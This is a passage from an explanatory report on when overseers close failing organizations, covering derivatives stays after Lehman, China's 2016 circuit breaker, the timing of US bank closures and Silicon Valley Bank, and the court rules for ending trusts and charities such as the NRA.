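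Partners began to protect themselves before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Lenders withdrew funding and demanded more collateral, and on Sunday dealers held an emergency session to trade among themselves and replace the positions they would lose if Lehman failed. Kimberly Summe, a lawyer who studied Lehman's derivatives, found that about 80 percent of its partners had ended their contracts within five weeks of the bankruptcy. Many of those contracts were with subsidiaries that had not yet filed, but the parent company had guaranteed the contracts, so its bankruptcy gave the partners the right to end them.

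Lehman's restructuring advisers estimated that the disorderly bankruptcy destroyed as much as $75 billion of value, although not all of that came from derivatives. Most partners closed their contracts after the filing, so the case is only indirect evidence that partners act before the overseer does. It does show what they stood to gain by acting quickly, since a partner with collateral could settle almost immediately while other creditors waited years for partial payment.

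Regulators responded by extending stays, which temporarily prevent partners from ending contracts with a firm just because it has entered resolution. When the FDIC takes over a failed bank, the bank's derivatives partners must wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day. If the FDIC moves the contracts to a buyer or a bridge bank before then, the partners lose the right to end them over the failure. Congress created a similar stay in 2010 for large financial companies such as Lehman.

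But courts in other countries might not have enforced an American stay. In November 2014, 18 of the world's largest banks agreed to write such stays into their contracts with one another, using a protocol from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. The protocol also limited a partner's right to end its contracts with a healthy subsidiary because the subsidiary's parent had gone bankrupt. In 2017 US regulators required the largest banks to include similar terms in their contracts with other partners.

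A stay binds people only after the overseer acts. A partner who expects a resolution can demand more collateral or refuse new trades beforehand, and a lender whose loan comes due every morning can decline to renew it. Stays are therefore more useful for preserving long contracts over a weekend than for stopping a run that has already begun.

### China's circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount. China introduced one after its CSI 300 index of large companies lost 45 percent between June and August 2015. From January 1, 2016, a 5 percent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

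*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives a timeline of what followed. On Monday, January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. It reached the second limit, 7 percent, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the second halt could stop them. On Thursday the index reached the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

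Regulators suspended the rule the next day, after the market had lost more than 10 percent in four trading days. CISI's *Circuit breakers* reports that a spokesman said the rule's negative effects were "greater than the positive effects".

China's two limits were unusually close together, with only two percentage points between a short pause and a closed market. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) explains that US trading generally stops for 15 minutes after falls of 7 and 13 percent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20 percent. A US investor who returns after the first halt can therefore see prices fall another six points before the next one. In March 2020, the US market reached its 7 percent limit on four days but never reached 13 percent.

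### Do traders rush toward a known trigger?

Economists call such a rush the magnet effect. A trader who wants to sell over the course of a day will sell sooner if a halt seems likely, and these early sales push the price toward the limit that triggers the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how investors trade when they anticipate a halt. As the market nears the limit that triggers one, prices become more volatile, large falls become more likely and trading surges. The paper's data support these predictions. MIT Sloan reports that in the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers prices. But Chen and colleagues also find that the rule can make investors better off if it prevents enough harmful speculation.

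The Chinese evidence is less clear. Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date. As the index approached the limit, they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the chance that prices would fall further. But sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, and demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of offers to meet it did not. In a comparison period without the rule, which included a fall large enough to have caused a halt, distance from the limit had no significant effect on jumps.

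That comparison supports a magnet effect, but a narrower one than the popular account of the crash describes. The rule lasted only four days, and other events could have caused some of the selling. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news, yet China's central bank set an unexpectedly weak exchange rate on the morning of January 7, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. A market that has already fallen 5 percent may also fall another 2 percent without a circuit breaker.

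Other studies of the period reached similar conclusions. Individual Chinese stocks have daily price limits, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull toward those limits grew sixfold as the market index came within 3 percent of a marketwide halt. Kim, Suardi and Zhao's *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market and slowed its adjustment to new information. Jian and colleagues list several studies of other markets that found a magnet effect and several that did not, but most concern limits on single stocks because marketwide halts are rare.

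Money market funds provide evidence closer to Schilling's model. These funds invest in short-term debt, and many investors use them like bank accounts. Under US rules adopted in 2014, a fund could block withdrawals or charge a fee for them once its most easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) finds that investors withdrew faster from funds closer to that limit in March 2020, and concludes that the rule made the run worse. Funds near the limit also had less cash to meet withdrawals, which gave investors another reason to leave. Regulators still found the evidence persuasive enough to abolish the link between the limit and these restrictions in 2023.

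### Becoming too costly to close

Managers who expect an overseer to weigh the harm of closing their organization against the benefits can also preempt it by making closure more harmful. OpenAI's staff and investors had this kind of influence over its board in 2023. The NRA's leaders instead tried to escape their overseer by filing for bankruptcy.

Banks can make a rescue more likely by taking the same risks as one another, as they have reason to do in the recovery game. Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Too Many to Fail* (2007) gives another reason. Healthy banks can buy a bank that fails alone, but when many fail together, too few buyers remain, and the regulator finds it better to rescue some of the failed banks.

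Suppose two banks can each lend to one of two industries. Each industry has an independent 10 percent chance of collapse, and a collapse ruins any bank that lent to it. If only one bank fails, the other buys it cheaply, and the buyer's owners gain 5. If both fail, the regulator rescues them, and the owners of each keep 20.

| | Banks lend to different industries | Banks lend to the same industry |
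|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 10% |
| Average gain to each bank's owners from purchases and rescues | 0.65 | 2 |

When two banks lend to the same industry, they are ten times as likely to fail together, even though neither is more likely to fail. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would therefore see nothing wrong. The owners gain from lending to the same industry whenever a rescue leaves them with more than they could make by buying a failed rival. Small banks have an especially strong incentive to copy others, because they can seldom afford to buy a large rival.

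A regulator can weaken this incentive by taking more from the owners of the banks it rescues. It can also help surviving banks buy failed ones, as Acharya and Yorulmazer propose in *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures* (2008). This gives a bank more to gain from being healthy when others are not, but it also makes the survivors larger.

A bank can gain protection by growing. Brewer and Jagtiani (2013), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, studied American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004. Buyers paid unusually high prices for mergers that took them past sizes at which investors expected the government to protect a bank. For eight deals that created banks with more than $100 billion in assets, they paid at least $15 billion extra in total. Investors in the buyers' stocks and bonds also tended to respond well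 to these deals.

Eight mergers are a small sample, and a buyer may pay more because a larger bank has lower costs or a stronger market position. The bond prices are useful here because bondholders gain directly if the government is more likely to prevent a default. Penas and Unal (2004), in *Gains in Bank Mergers*, found that bondholders gained from mergers partly because the new bank had become too big to fail and partly because its business was more varied. Benston, Hunter and Wall (1995) found that prices in 1980s mergers fit a search for steadier earnings better than an attempt to exploit deposit insurance. Protection from closure was therefore probably one motive among several, and it mattered most for banks close to a protected size.

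Overseers sometimes create this protection themselves, as the Swiss authorities did when they arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS.

### Secrecy, stays and graduated steps

An overseer can try to prevent a run by keeping secret the limit at which it will step in. In Schilling's model, a secret limit cannot do better than the best published one, because depositors weigh all the limits they consider possible. But secrecy can make a run less likely if the regulator sometimes has to act very early. Suppose it is equally likely to step in after the bank has sold 5 percent of its assets or 50 percent. If it announces the limit each time, the chance of a run averages about 51 percent. If depositors know only the odds, the chance is about 46 percent.

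Keeping the limit secret weakens the threat's effect on managers, who cannot be sure how much capital will keep their bank open. It also favors insiders, because anyone who learns the limit can leave before the others. As with constructive ambiguity, outsiders cannot tell whether the overseer is bluffing. US bank supervisors publish the capital levels that require them to act but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. Managers know the general rule, but depositors have to judge from a bank's accounts how close the bank is to breaking it.

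Stays leave the trigger public and restrict what people can do after it. They give the overseer time to find a buyer, but partners cannot protect themselves in the meantime while prices move against them. A stay of a day or two does little harm to most partners. A freeze of several months would give the overseer more time, but everyone would have a much stronger reason to leave before it began.

Graduated steps, like those of the enforcement pyramid, are least likely to cause a rush when each one changes people's incentives only slightly. China's circuit breaker had steps, but the second was so severe and so close to the first that the first served as a warning to sell. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of the price level and shows that this weakens the magnet effect, but ordinary investors would find such a rule harder to follow. Under the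 2023 reform of money market funds, some funds that serve institutions must generally charge departing investors for the cost of large withdrawals, and funds can no longer block withdrawals just because their easily sold assets have fallen below a fixed level.

While an overseer works through the milder of its graduated steps, a dangerous organization keeps operating, and its managers have time to move assets or hide losses. When most of the harm could happen within hours, the overseer may need to be able to act at once, even if that prompts some depositors, partners or managers to act first.

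## Whether bank supervisors close banks too late

When a bank's losses mount for months, its supervisor does not know whether it will fail, and other banks that looked just as weak have recovered. A bank's failure therefore does not by itself show that its supervisor should have closed it sooner. Supervisors close banks too late only if earlier closure would have done better on average across both the weak banks that failed and those that recovered. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, which has had two large waves of bank failures since 1980 and changed its closure rules between them.

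### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose to record levels around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Hundtofte (2017) reports in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* that the federal fund that insured their deposits had $6 billion and 34 employees in 1980. Dealing with all the insolvent institutions it insured would have cost more than $25 billion.

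Regulators therefore let many of them stay open from 1982 to 1989. This gave the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose an association owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 95. If it invests safely, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses 5. Now suppose it makes a risky investment that has a 40 percent chance of turning the assets into 115 and otherwise turns them into 70. The investment loses money on average, but the owners gain 6 on average, while the fund's average loss rises to 18.

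Hundtofte compares states where regulators left many undercapitalized institutions open, a policy called forbearance, with states where they closed more of them. Much of the difference had long-standing causes, including a separate charter that some states offered savings banks. The better-funded FDIC insured and supervised banks with this charter, so weak institutions in those states were less likely to stay open. States with more forbearance had more risky real estate lending and faster growth in house prices during the 1980s. After forbearance ended, they had a larger real estate bust, and their economic output fell by more than 3 percent relative to other states. Other lenders in the same areas also made riskier loans, so the harm spread well beyond the institutions that regulators had left open.

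Such a comparison cannot rule out every other difference between states, but Hundtofte finds no sign that the states with more forbearance responded differently to earlier booms and recessions. In 1989 Congress provided money to close the insolvent institutions. By 1995 more than 1,000 savings and loans had failed, and taxpayers paid most of the cost of about $150 billion.

### Prompt corrective action

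Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the main thresholds for capital as a share of total assets. Regulators also use ratios that give more weight to risky assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
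| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to raise capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The supervisor can order a sale of shares or a merger, cap deposit interest rates and replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The supervisor must generally close the bank within 90 days |

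The supervisor can extend the 90-day deadline if the FDIC agrees that another course would work better. After about a year, the supervisor must close a bank that is still critically undercapitalized unless the bank has a positive net worth and meets other strict conditions, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

Closing a bank at 2 percent capital, while its owners still have a stake, should leave the insurance fund with little or no loss. In practice, the fund has lost much more. One reason is that a bank's reported capital depends on how quickly it admits that borrowers will not repay. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, but 8 of those assets are loans to borrowers who have stopped paying, and it will lose half of that amount. Until it writes off the loss, it reports a capital ratio of 5 percent and counts as well capitalized. Writing off the 4 would reduce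 its ratio to about 1 percent, low enough for closure.

Examiners correct some of these figures. Correia and colleagues find that the average failing bank's capital ratio fell by about 9 percentage points in its last five years, and that about 4 of those points appeared only after the bank revised its accounts. Many of these revisions follow examinations. In the quarter after an examination, banks within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising their capital downward, compared with 7 percent for all banks.

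Even so, supervisors had taken formal prompt corrective action against only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023. Many of the others fell into the lowest capital categories only just before they failed, which left little time for the required steps. Supervisors had taken some public enforcement action, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice, against more than 80 percent of them.

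In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Correia and colleagues emphasize that supervisors usually base closures on a bank's reported capital, which their own examinations partly determine. A fixed trigger therefore leaves supervisors a good deal of discretion. They can delay a closure without breaking the rule by accepting a bank's optimistic view of its loans.

### What earlier closures might have saved

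Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, studied 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $49.8 billion. They conclude that delay in closing them may have accounted for as much as $18.5 billion of that, or 37 percent.

The estimate compares what happened with what would have happened under a stricter closure rule. A summary from Florida Atlantic University, *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017), explains that Cole and White kept the 2 percent threshold but first reduced each bank's capital by a standard amount for loans and other assets that had stopped paying. By this measure, the banks crossed the threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Regulators could have made this calculation at the time, because it uses figures that the banks had already published.

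The estimate relies on hindsight because it covers only banks that failed. It counts the savings from closing those 433 banks sooner but leaves out any bank that would have crossed the adjusted threshold and then recovered. The savings average about $43 million per failed bank. If mistakenly closing a bank also costs $43 million, the stricter rule saves money only if it closes fewer than 433 banks that would have survived. At half that cost, the limit is about 870.

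Closing banks early could mean closing many that would have survived. US examiners rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and Correia and colleagues find that about 30 percent of banks rated 5 fail within three years. If supervisors closed every bank rated 5, then for each bank that would have failed within three years, they would close more than two that would have survived that long. If closing a failing bank early saves $43 million, this policy is worthwhile only if a mistaken closure costs less than about $18 million. But some of these banks probably survive because supervisors make them raise capital or find a buyer, so their survival does not show that they were sound when they received the rating.

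The $18.5 billion may also include losses that earlier closure would not have prevented. If property prices are falling, a bank's loans lose value whether the bank or the FDIC holds them. The FDIC can avoid this by selling the loans quickly, but buyers who expect further losses will offer less. Failed banks attracted only a third to a half as many bidders in 2009–2011 as in 2012–2014. Closing hundreds of banks one year sooner would have put more of them on sale when buyers were scarce.

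A stricter rule would also change what banks do. Some would raise capital sooner, which could save the FDIC more than the estimate suggests. Others would try to hide bad loans by lending troubled borrowers the money to keep up their payments. Cole and White make a strong case that many of these banks were in deep trouble a year before they closed, but their estimate is better read as an upper limit on the savings than as the net benefit of a stricter rule.

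### Strict and lenient examiners

Correia and colleagues avoid part of the hindsight problem by comparing similar banks under stricter and more lenient supervision, including banks that survived. Federal and state examiners take turns leading the examinations of many smaller state-chartered banks, and earlier research found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a bank whose last examination had been state-led was likely to have a federal one next. The schedule did not depend on the bank's health, and banks due for a federal examination closely resembled the others in size, capital, profits and bad loans.

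This early difference had lasting effects because federal examiners were more likely to label a bank as troubled, and banks with that label received more examinations for the rest of the crisis.

| Outcome from late 2008 to the end of 2013 | Average | Effect of stricter supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banks that failed | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's closure | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
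| Insurance fund's loss, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | 9 percentage points lower |
| Growth in lending | 14% | 6 percentage points lower |
| Growth in number of branches | 6% | 3 percentage points lower |

The evidence on failures is the strongest because it comes from about 3,600 banks. The results on timing and losses come from only 116 failures, and given the margin of error, the reduction in losses could be anywhere from about zero to 19 percentage points.

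Strict supervision led to earlier and cheaper failures, but Correia and colleagues estimate that closing banks sooner explains at most about a third of the reduction in losses. Strict examiners also made banks pay smaller dividends, which left more money in the banks, and produced more accurate accounts, which may have helped the FDIC sell the failed banks. They probably also closed some healthier banks, which lowers the average loss per failure even if those banks would have survived.

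The insurance fund's total losses may therefore have risen. Suppose lenient examiners oversee 100 banks, each with assets of 100. Two fail, and the fund loses 28 on each, or 56 in total. Strict examiners oversee 100 similar banks. Five fail, and the fund loses 19 on each, or 95 in total. These figures roughly match the estimates if half the banks had strict supervision. Strictness would still have saved the fund money if the extra banks that failed under it would otherwise have failed later at greater cost. But US bank failures fell to a handful a year soon after 2013, so many of the weak banks that lenient examiners left open probably recovered or found buyers.

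Stricter supervision also hurt borrowers by reducing all the main kinds of lending, including business loans, which had lower default rates than real estate loans. Some of the lost lending would have gone to borrowers who could never repay, and cutting that part was useful. The difference in lending had disappeared by the end of 2018, but a business that needed a loan in 2010 may not have been able to wait.

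Strict examiners made banks recognize losses earlier and made individual failures less costly, but they also caused more closures and reduced credit during a recession. Correia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether US supervision is too strict or too lenient overall. Tomy, a University of Chicago researcher who commented on the paper at a 2026 conference, adds that state examiners may be reluctant to give bad ratings because they care about local jobs and credit, while federal examiners may care more about national stability. The results mainly concern small banks with bad loans, and supervision of large banks may work differently.

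Tomy also questions how much supervisors know in advance. Only 7 percent of banks within a year of failure had one of the two best ratings, which Correia and colleagues take as evidence that failures rarely surprise supervisors. But examiners might give a bank a 5 only once its failure is obvious to everyone, partly to protect their own reputations. The 2026 conference slides by Correia and colleagues support part of this criticism. Ratings predict failure very well a year ahead, but four to five years ahead they do worse than simple measures from banks' accounts, such as lending growth.

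### Why supervisors delayed

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, tried to infer regulators' motives from their decisions. They modeled a regulator who repeatedly chooses whether to close a troubled bank or wait. Closing it is final, while waiting gives the bank a chance to recover but may increase the eventual cost to the insurance fund. Under this model, if regulators often left a certain kind of bank open even though closing it would probably have saved the fund money, that is evidence that they had some other reason not to close it.

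From 1986 to 1992, regulators were reluctant to close the largest and smallest troubled banks. They also responded to political influence and tried to put off costs. *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a summary from the University of Texas at Dallas, adds that they avoided closing banks with large property holdings.

A regulator who gives less weight to future costs may keep delaying a bank's closure. Suppose closing the bank costs 20 now and the cost grows by 20 percent a year. A regulator who gives next year's costs only 80 percent of the weight of this year's will compare 20 now with 80 percent of 24, or 19.2, and wait. The next year, the regulator will compare 24 with 80 percent of 28.8, or about 23, and wait again. Each delay seems to save a little, but after four years the cost has more than doubled.

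According to the University of Texas summary, these problems had disappeared by 2008–2012. Wardlaw credits regulators for examining their own mistakes after the earlier crisis. Prompt corrective action and better funding of the insurance system may also have helped, but comparing two periods cannot separate these causes. The method can also make good judgment look like bias. If a regulator spared a bank because of favorable information that the researchers lacked, the regulator would appear to have had another motive.

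Cole and White nevertheless find long delays in the later crisis. Both results could be right if regulators had stopped favoring particular banks but still acted late because they relied on reported capital that left out expected losses. In that case, measuring capital better would do more good than further protecting regulators from politicians.

### When forbearance is the better policy

Even a supervisor who measures losses accurately may do best to leave an insolvent bank open. In Kocherlakota and Shim's model, described earlier, the right choice depends on how likely a collapse in collateral values seemed beforehand.

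Suppose depositors put 100 into a bank, which lends it to businesses. The businesses' projects will pay 150 if they are completed, but stopping them early recovers only the original 100. The businesses repay because they would otherwise lose their land. If the land keeps its value, the bank can collect up to 150, enough to repay depositors and pay taxpayers an insurance premium of up to 50. If the land becomes worthless, the businesses can give it up and keep the proceeds of their projects, and taxpayers have to repay the depositors.

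If the chance of a collapse is 20 percent, taxpayers pay 20 on average. A premium of 25 in the other 80 percent of cases covers this, so taxpayers will agree to insure the deposits fully. When a collapse comes, the best policy is forbearance, because a completed project is worth more than a stopped one.

If the chance of a collapse is 50 percent, taxpayers would need a premium of 100, but the bank can pay only 50, so they will refuse to insure deposits unless the regulator promises to stop half the projects after a collapse. Stopping half the projects recovers 50 for the depositors and leaves taxpayers to pay the other 50, which the premium covers. The projects therefore can't start without a commitment to prompt closure.

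Stopping the projects still destroys value when the time comes, so the regulator will be tempted to break its promise. This is the commitment problem again, and a fixed rule such as prompt corrective action can help. If a collapse could happen at any of several dates, the regulator should plan first on stopping projects close to completion, because they have the least growth left to lose. It needs to stop projects after an early collapse only if collapses are so likely that the later closures would not recover enough money.

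Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's response to its 1990s banking crisis may have been reasonable by this standard. When land prices fell, regulators guaranteed all deposits and avoided closing weak banks. Critics blame this forbearance for years of poor growth. Hundtofte cites research showing that Japanese banks kept lending to failing companies, which hurt healthier competitors, while Scandinavian countries acted quickly against weak banks in the early 1990s and recovered sooner.

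The model leaves out bankers' temptation to gamble, which is the strongest argument against forbearance. The rise in interest rates around 1980 was also a surprise, but letting savings and loans stay open encouraged reckless lending. The model justifies forbearance only when premiums collected in good times can pay for it, and the savings and loans' insurance fund had collected far too little to cover their losses. In Shim's model, where bankers can take hidden risks, prompt action is always best.

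A supervisor therefore needs to know why a bank is insolvent as well as how insolvent it is. Waiting is easiest to justify when an unlikely event has hurt a carefully run bank whose borrowers still have good projects, and the supervisor can keep the bank from taking new gambles. But regulators can call almost any crisis a surprise afterward, and a fall in land prices often also exposes careless lending. Taxpayers would have more reason to trust forbearance if regulators said in advance which events would justify it.

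### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a capital ratio of about 8 percent at the end of 2022, above the 5 percent threshold for a well-capitalized bank. Correia and colleagues report that examiners rated it 2, or "satisfactory". Neither measure gave supervisors a reason to close the bank before the run in March 2023, and the 90-day deadline never applied.

The bank's reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. The bank had bought long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at their original cost if it plans to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, the bank's losses on bonds carried this way were about $15 billion, and its equity was about $16 billion. Subtracting the losses would have left a capital ratio of less than 1 percent, below the 2 percent trigger.

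Savings and loans had suffered the same kind of loss around 1980, when rising rates reduced the value of their mortgages. The rule Congress wrote after that crisis still relies mainly on accounting values, which recognize such losses slowly. Cole and White's adjusted ratio would not have helped either, because it penalizes assets that have stopped paying, and these bonds were still paying in full.

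Calomiris (2025) argues that supervisors should measure a bank's capital by its economic value and pay attention to market prices. He cites research on Chicago in June 1932 as evidence that markets can identify weak banks. The share prices and borrowing costs of banks that later failed had already marked them as weaker than the survivors.

A trigger based on market values would have closed Silicon Valley Bank months before the run, but it could also have closed many banks that survived. US banks had about $620 billion of unrealized losses on bonds at the end of 2022, and only five of roughly 4,700 banks failed in 2023. Subtracting only bond losses also ignores changes in the value of deposits. When interest rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank because replacing them would cost more. That gain can offset much of the loss on bonds, but only if the depositors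 stay.

Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had good reason to leave, since more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Most of the banks in the studies of delay were very different. Correia and colleagues find that large withdrawals rarely precede modern US bank closures, because insured depositors have little reason to run. Runs are not usually random, however. *Bank Failures* (2026) examines a historical sample of 2,887 failed banks and finds that they had less capital and more bad loans than survivors even five years before they failed, and that failures during major crises followed similar weakness.

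A useful warning about Silicon Valley Bank would have been based on both its bond losses and its dependence on uninsured deposits. Closing the bank in 2022 on that evidence would have been hard to defend, because it was still meeting withdrawals and might have earned enough to cover the losses. But supervisors could have ordered it to raise capital while investors were still willing to provide it. If the warning had proved false, the bank would have stayed open with more capital than it needed.

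## When trust and charity law allows an organization to be ended

The law leaves most decisions about ending trusts and charities to judges, who since the nineteenth century have worked out whose wishes count, what kind of harm justifies ending one, and which milder measures come first. A bank supervisor can often close a bank on its own authority and may have only a day to decide, but trusts and charities seldom collapse that quickly.

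### Ending a private trust

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for other people, called the beneficiaries. The trustee legally owns the property but must follow the settlor's instructions and may not use it for personal gain. If the trustee breaks these rules, the beneficiaries can sue.

Under the rule in the English case *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries can end a trust earlier than its creator intended if they are all adults of sound mind and all the property belongs to them. In that case, a man had left stock in trust for Daniel Wright Vautier, with instructions to reinvest the dividends and hand everything over when Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for all of it at 21, then the age of adulthood. The court agreed because nobody else had a claim to the stock, so the delay protected only Vautier, and he was free to decline that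 protection.

A Massachusetts court took the opposite view in *Claflin v Claflin* (1889). Wilbur Claflin had left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son sued for the remaining money before he was 25. Nobody else had a claim to it, but the court refused because the father had chosen the ages deliberately and his plan was lawful. Most American courts came to hold that beneficiaries cannot end a trust early if doing so would defeat a "material purpose" of the person who created it.

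The English rule risks letting a 21-year-old waste an inheritance, while the American rule risks keeping money from a 22-year-old who needs it for medical school. Under the English rule, the people who decide to end the trust bear the loss if they are wrong, so a court has less reason to second-guess them. American courts also give weight to the settlor's wishes, even after the settlor has died.

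The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, relaxes the *Claflin* rule by giving several grounds for ending a private trust.

| Ground | Who acts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that includes the settlor | The settlor and all the beneficiaries, in some states with a court's approval | Nothing more, even if a material purpose is unfinished |
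| Agreement without the settlor | A court, at the request of all the beneficiaries | No material purpose requires the trust to continue |
| Unforeseen circumstances | A court | Ending the trust would further the settlor's purposes |
| No purpose left | Nobody has to act, though a court can confirm it | The purposes are complete, unlawful or impossible |
| Trust too small | The trustee, after notifying the beneficiaries, or a court | The property does not justify the cost of running the trust |

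If some beneficiaries object, a court can still end the trust on either of the first two grounds, as long as it adequately protects those who did not agree.

The last ground is that a trust is too small to justify the cost of running it. Suppose a trust of $40,000 earns 4 percent a year, or $1,600, and its trustee charges $3,000 a year. The trust loses $1,400 in the first year and slightly more in each later year. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Modification or termination of uneconomic trust* lets a trustee end a trust worth less than $50,000 without going to court. Sections with the same title from the Maine Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly set the limit at $100,000. In Illinois, the trustee must also conclude that the costs would substantially impair the trust's purpose, which is harder to show if the trust is expensive but still serves that purpose.

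Trustees may have their own reasons to keep a trust going or to end it. A professional trustee earns fees for as long as the trust lasts, while a trustee who is also a beneficiary may get the money sooner by ending it. The text published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes deals with the second problem by excluding any trust whose assets would go to the trustee or to someone the trustee must support.

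Settlors can draft around many of these rules. An English settlor can leave a share to unborn grandchildren, so the living beneficiaries never own the whole trust and cannot end it alone. Since 1958, however, English courts have been able to consent on behalf of children and the unborn if the change benefits them. American settlors often add a spendthrift clause, which stops beneficiaries from selling their interest and most creditors from seizing it. Some courts treat such a clause as proof of a material purpose, although the Code's drafters advised against presuming this. A settlor can also explicitly state a material purpose, such as protecting a son from his gambling.

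In North Carolina, a settlor can exclude the trustee's power to end a small trust by naming the relevant section in the trust document. Under the Uniform Trust Code, though, a settlor cannot take away the court's power to end a trust. Settlors who worry more about a trust lasting too long can name a trust protector, an outsider who may change or end the trust without asking a judge.

### What courts try first for a charity

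The people a charity serves cannot meet and agree to close it, because they may include every cancer patient in a state or students who are not yet born. The state attorney general enforces the charity's purpose on their behalf. Two attorneys general used this supervisory power to negotiate agreements with OpenAI.

If a charity's leaders steal or waste its money, a court can remove them, make them repay it and ban them from running charities. The charity itself can continue under new leaders. If the charity's purpose can no longer be carried out, the court can redirect its assets to a similar purpose, a practice called cy pres, Norman French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. By the time a Massachusetts court decided what to do with the money in *Jackson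 v. Phillips* (1867), the United States had abolished slavery. The court directed the money to educating and supporting freed people.

Courts will not redirect a charity's money just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil stock worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, California. A takeover soon raised its value to about $260 million. The foundation in charge asked the court to let it spend some of the money in poorer neighboring counties, since Marin was one of the richest in the country. In 1986 a judge refused, because it was still possible to spend the money in Marin.

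Cy pres can also reduce the loss from closing a charity. New York's attorney general petitioned to dissolve the Kermit Gitenstein Foundation and proposed giving its assets to charities with similar activities, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. This works well for a foundation that mainly makes grants, because another charity can do the same with the money, but it preserves much less of an organization whose members, staff and reputation matter more than its money.

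### The National Rifle Association

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, began investigating the NRA in 2019, after The Trace, a news outlet that covers guns, reported on its finances with *The New Yorker*. She sued in August 2020. According to the March 2022 decision published by FindLaw, she alleged that the NRA had spent more than $1 million over four years on private flights without its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, on board. She also alleged that LaPierre had secured a contract that would pay him more after he left than he earned in the job, and that he had punished board members who questioned the spending.

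James relied on two parts of New York's law on nonprofit corporations. One allows her to seek to dissolve a corporation that does business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner". The other applies when the people in control of a corporation have looted or wasted its assets.

Shortly before it filed for bankruptcy in January 2021, the NRA set up a shell company in Texas so that it could file there. LaPierre told only the three board members on a litigation committee about the plan. The NRA's general counsel learned of the decision on the day of the filing. The treasurer, who had wired $5 million to the NRA's law firm in the preceding weeks, did not know of the plan either.

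A federal judge dismissed the petition in May 2021 after a twelve-day trial and called the secrecy "nothing less than shocking". James later alleged that the attempt had cost the NRA tens of millions of dollars, which would mean that her effort to protect the members' money led LaPierre to spend much more of it.

In March 2022 Judge Joel Cohen dismissed the request for dissolution, even though he had to assume at that stage that all of James's accusations were true. He applied a test from 1890, when New York's highest court approved the dissolution of a sugar refiner that had joined a monopoly. The test requires the attorney general to show a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" that harms the public.

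By James's own account, the main victims were the NRA and its members. She had not alleged that the NRA gained from the misconduct, existed mainly to carry it out or could not continue its legitimate work under other leaders. Cohen also gave weight to the members' rights to free speech and association. The editorial board of *The Washington Post*, a fierce critic of the NRA, had opposed dissolving it.

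Cohen contrasted the NRA with corporations that had harmed outsiders or existed mainly as a cover for something illegal. Northern Leasing had tricked small business owners into grossly unfair leases for credit card machines. Oliver Schools had used refunds it owed former students to cover its cash shortages. In a third case, a court let the attorney general seek dissolution of a corporation that was a front for a pedophilia organization.

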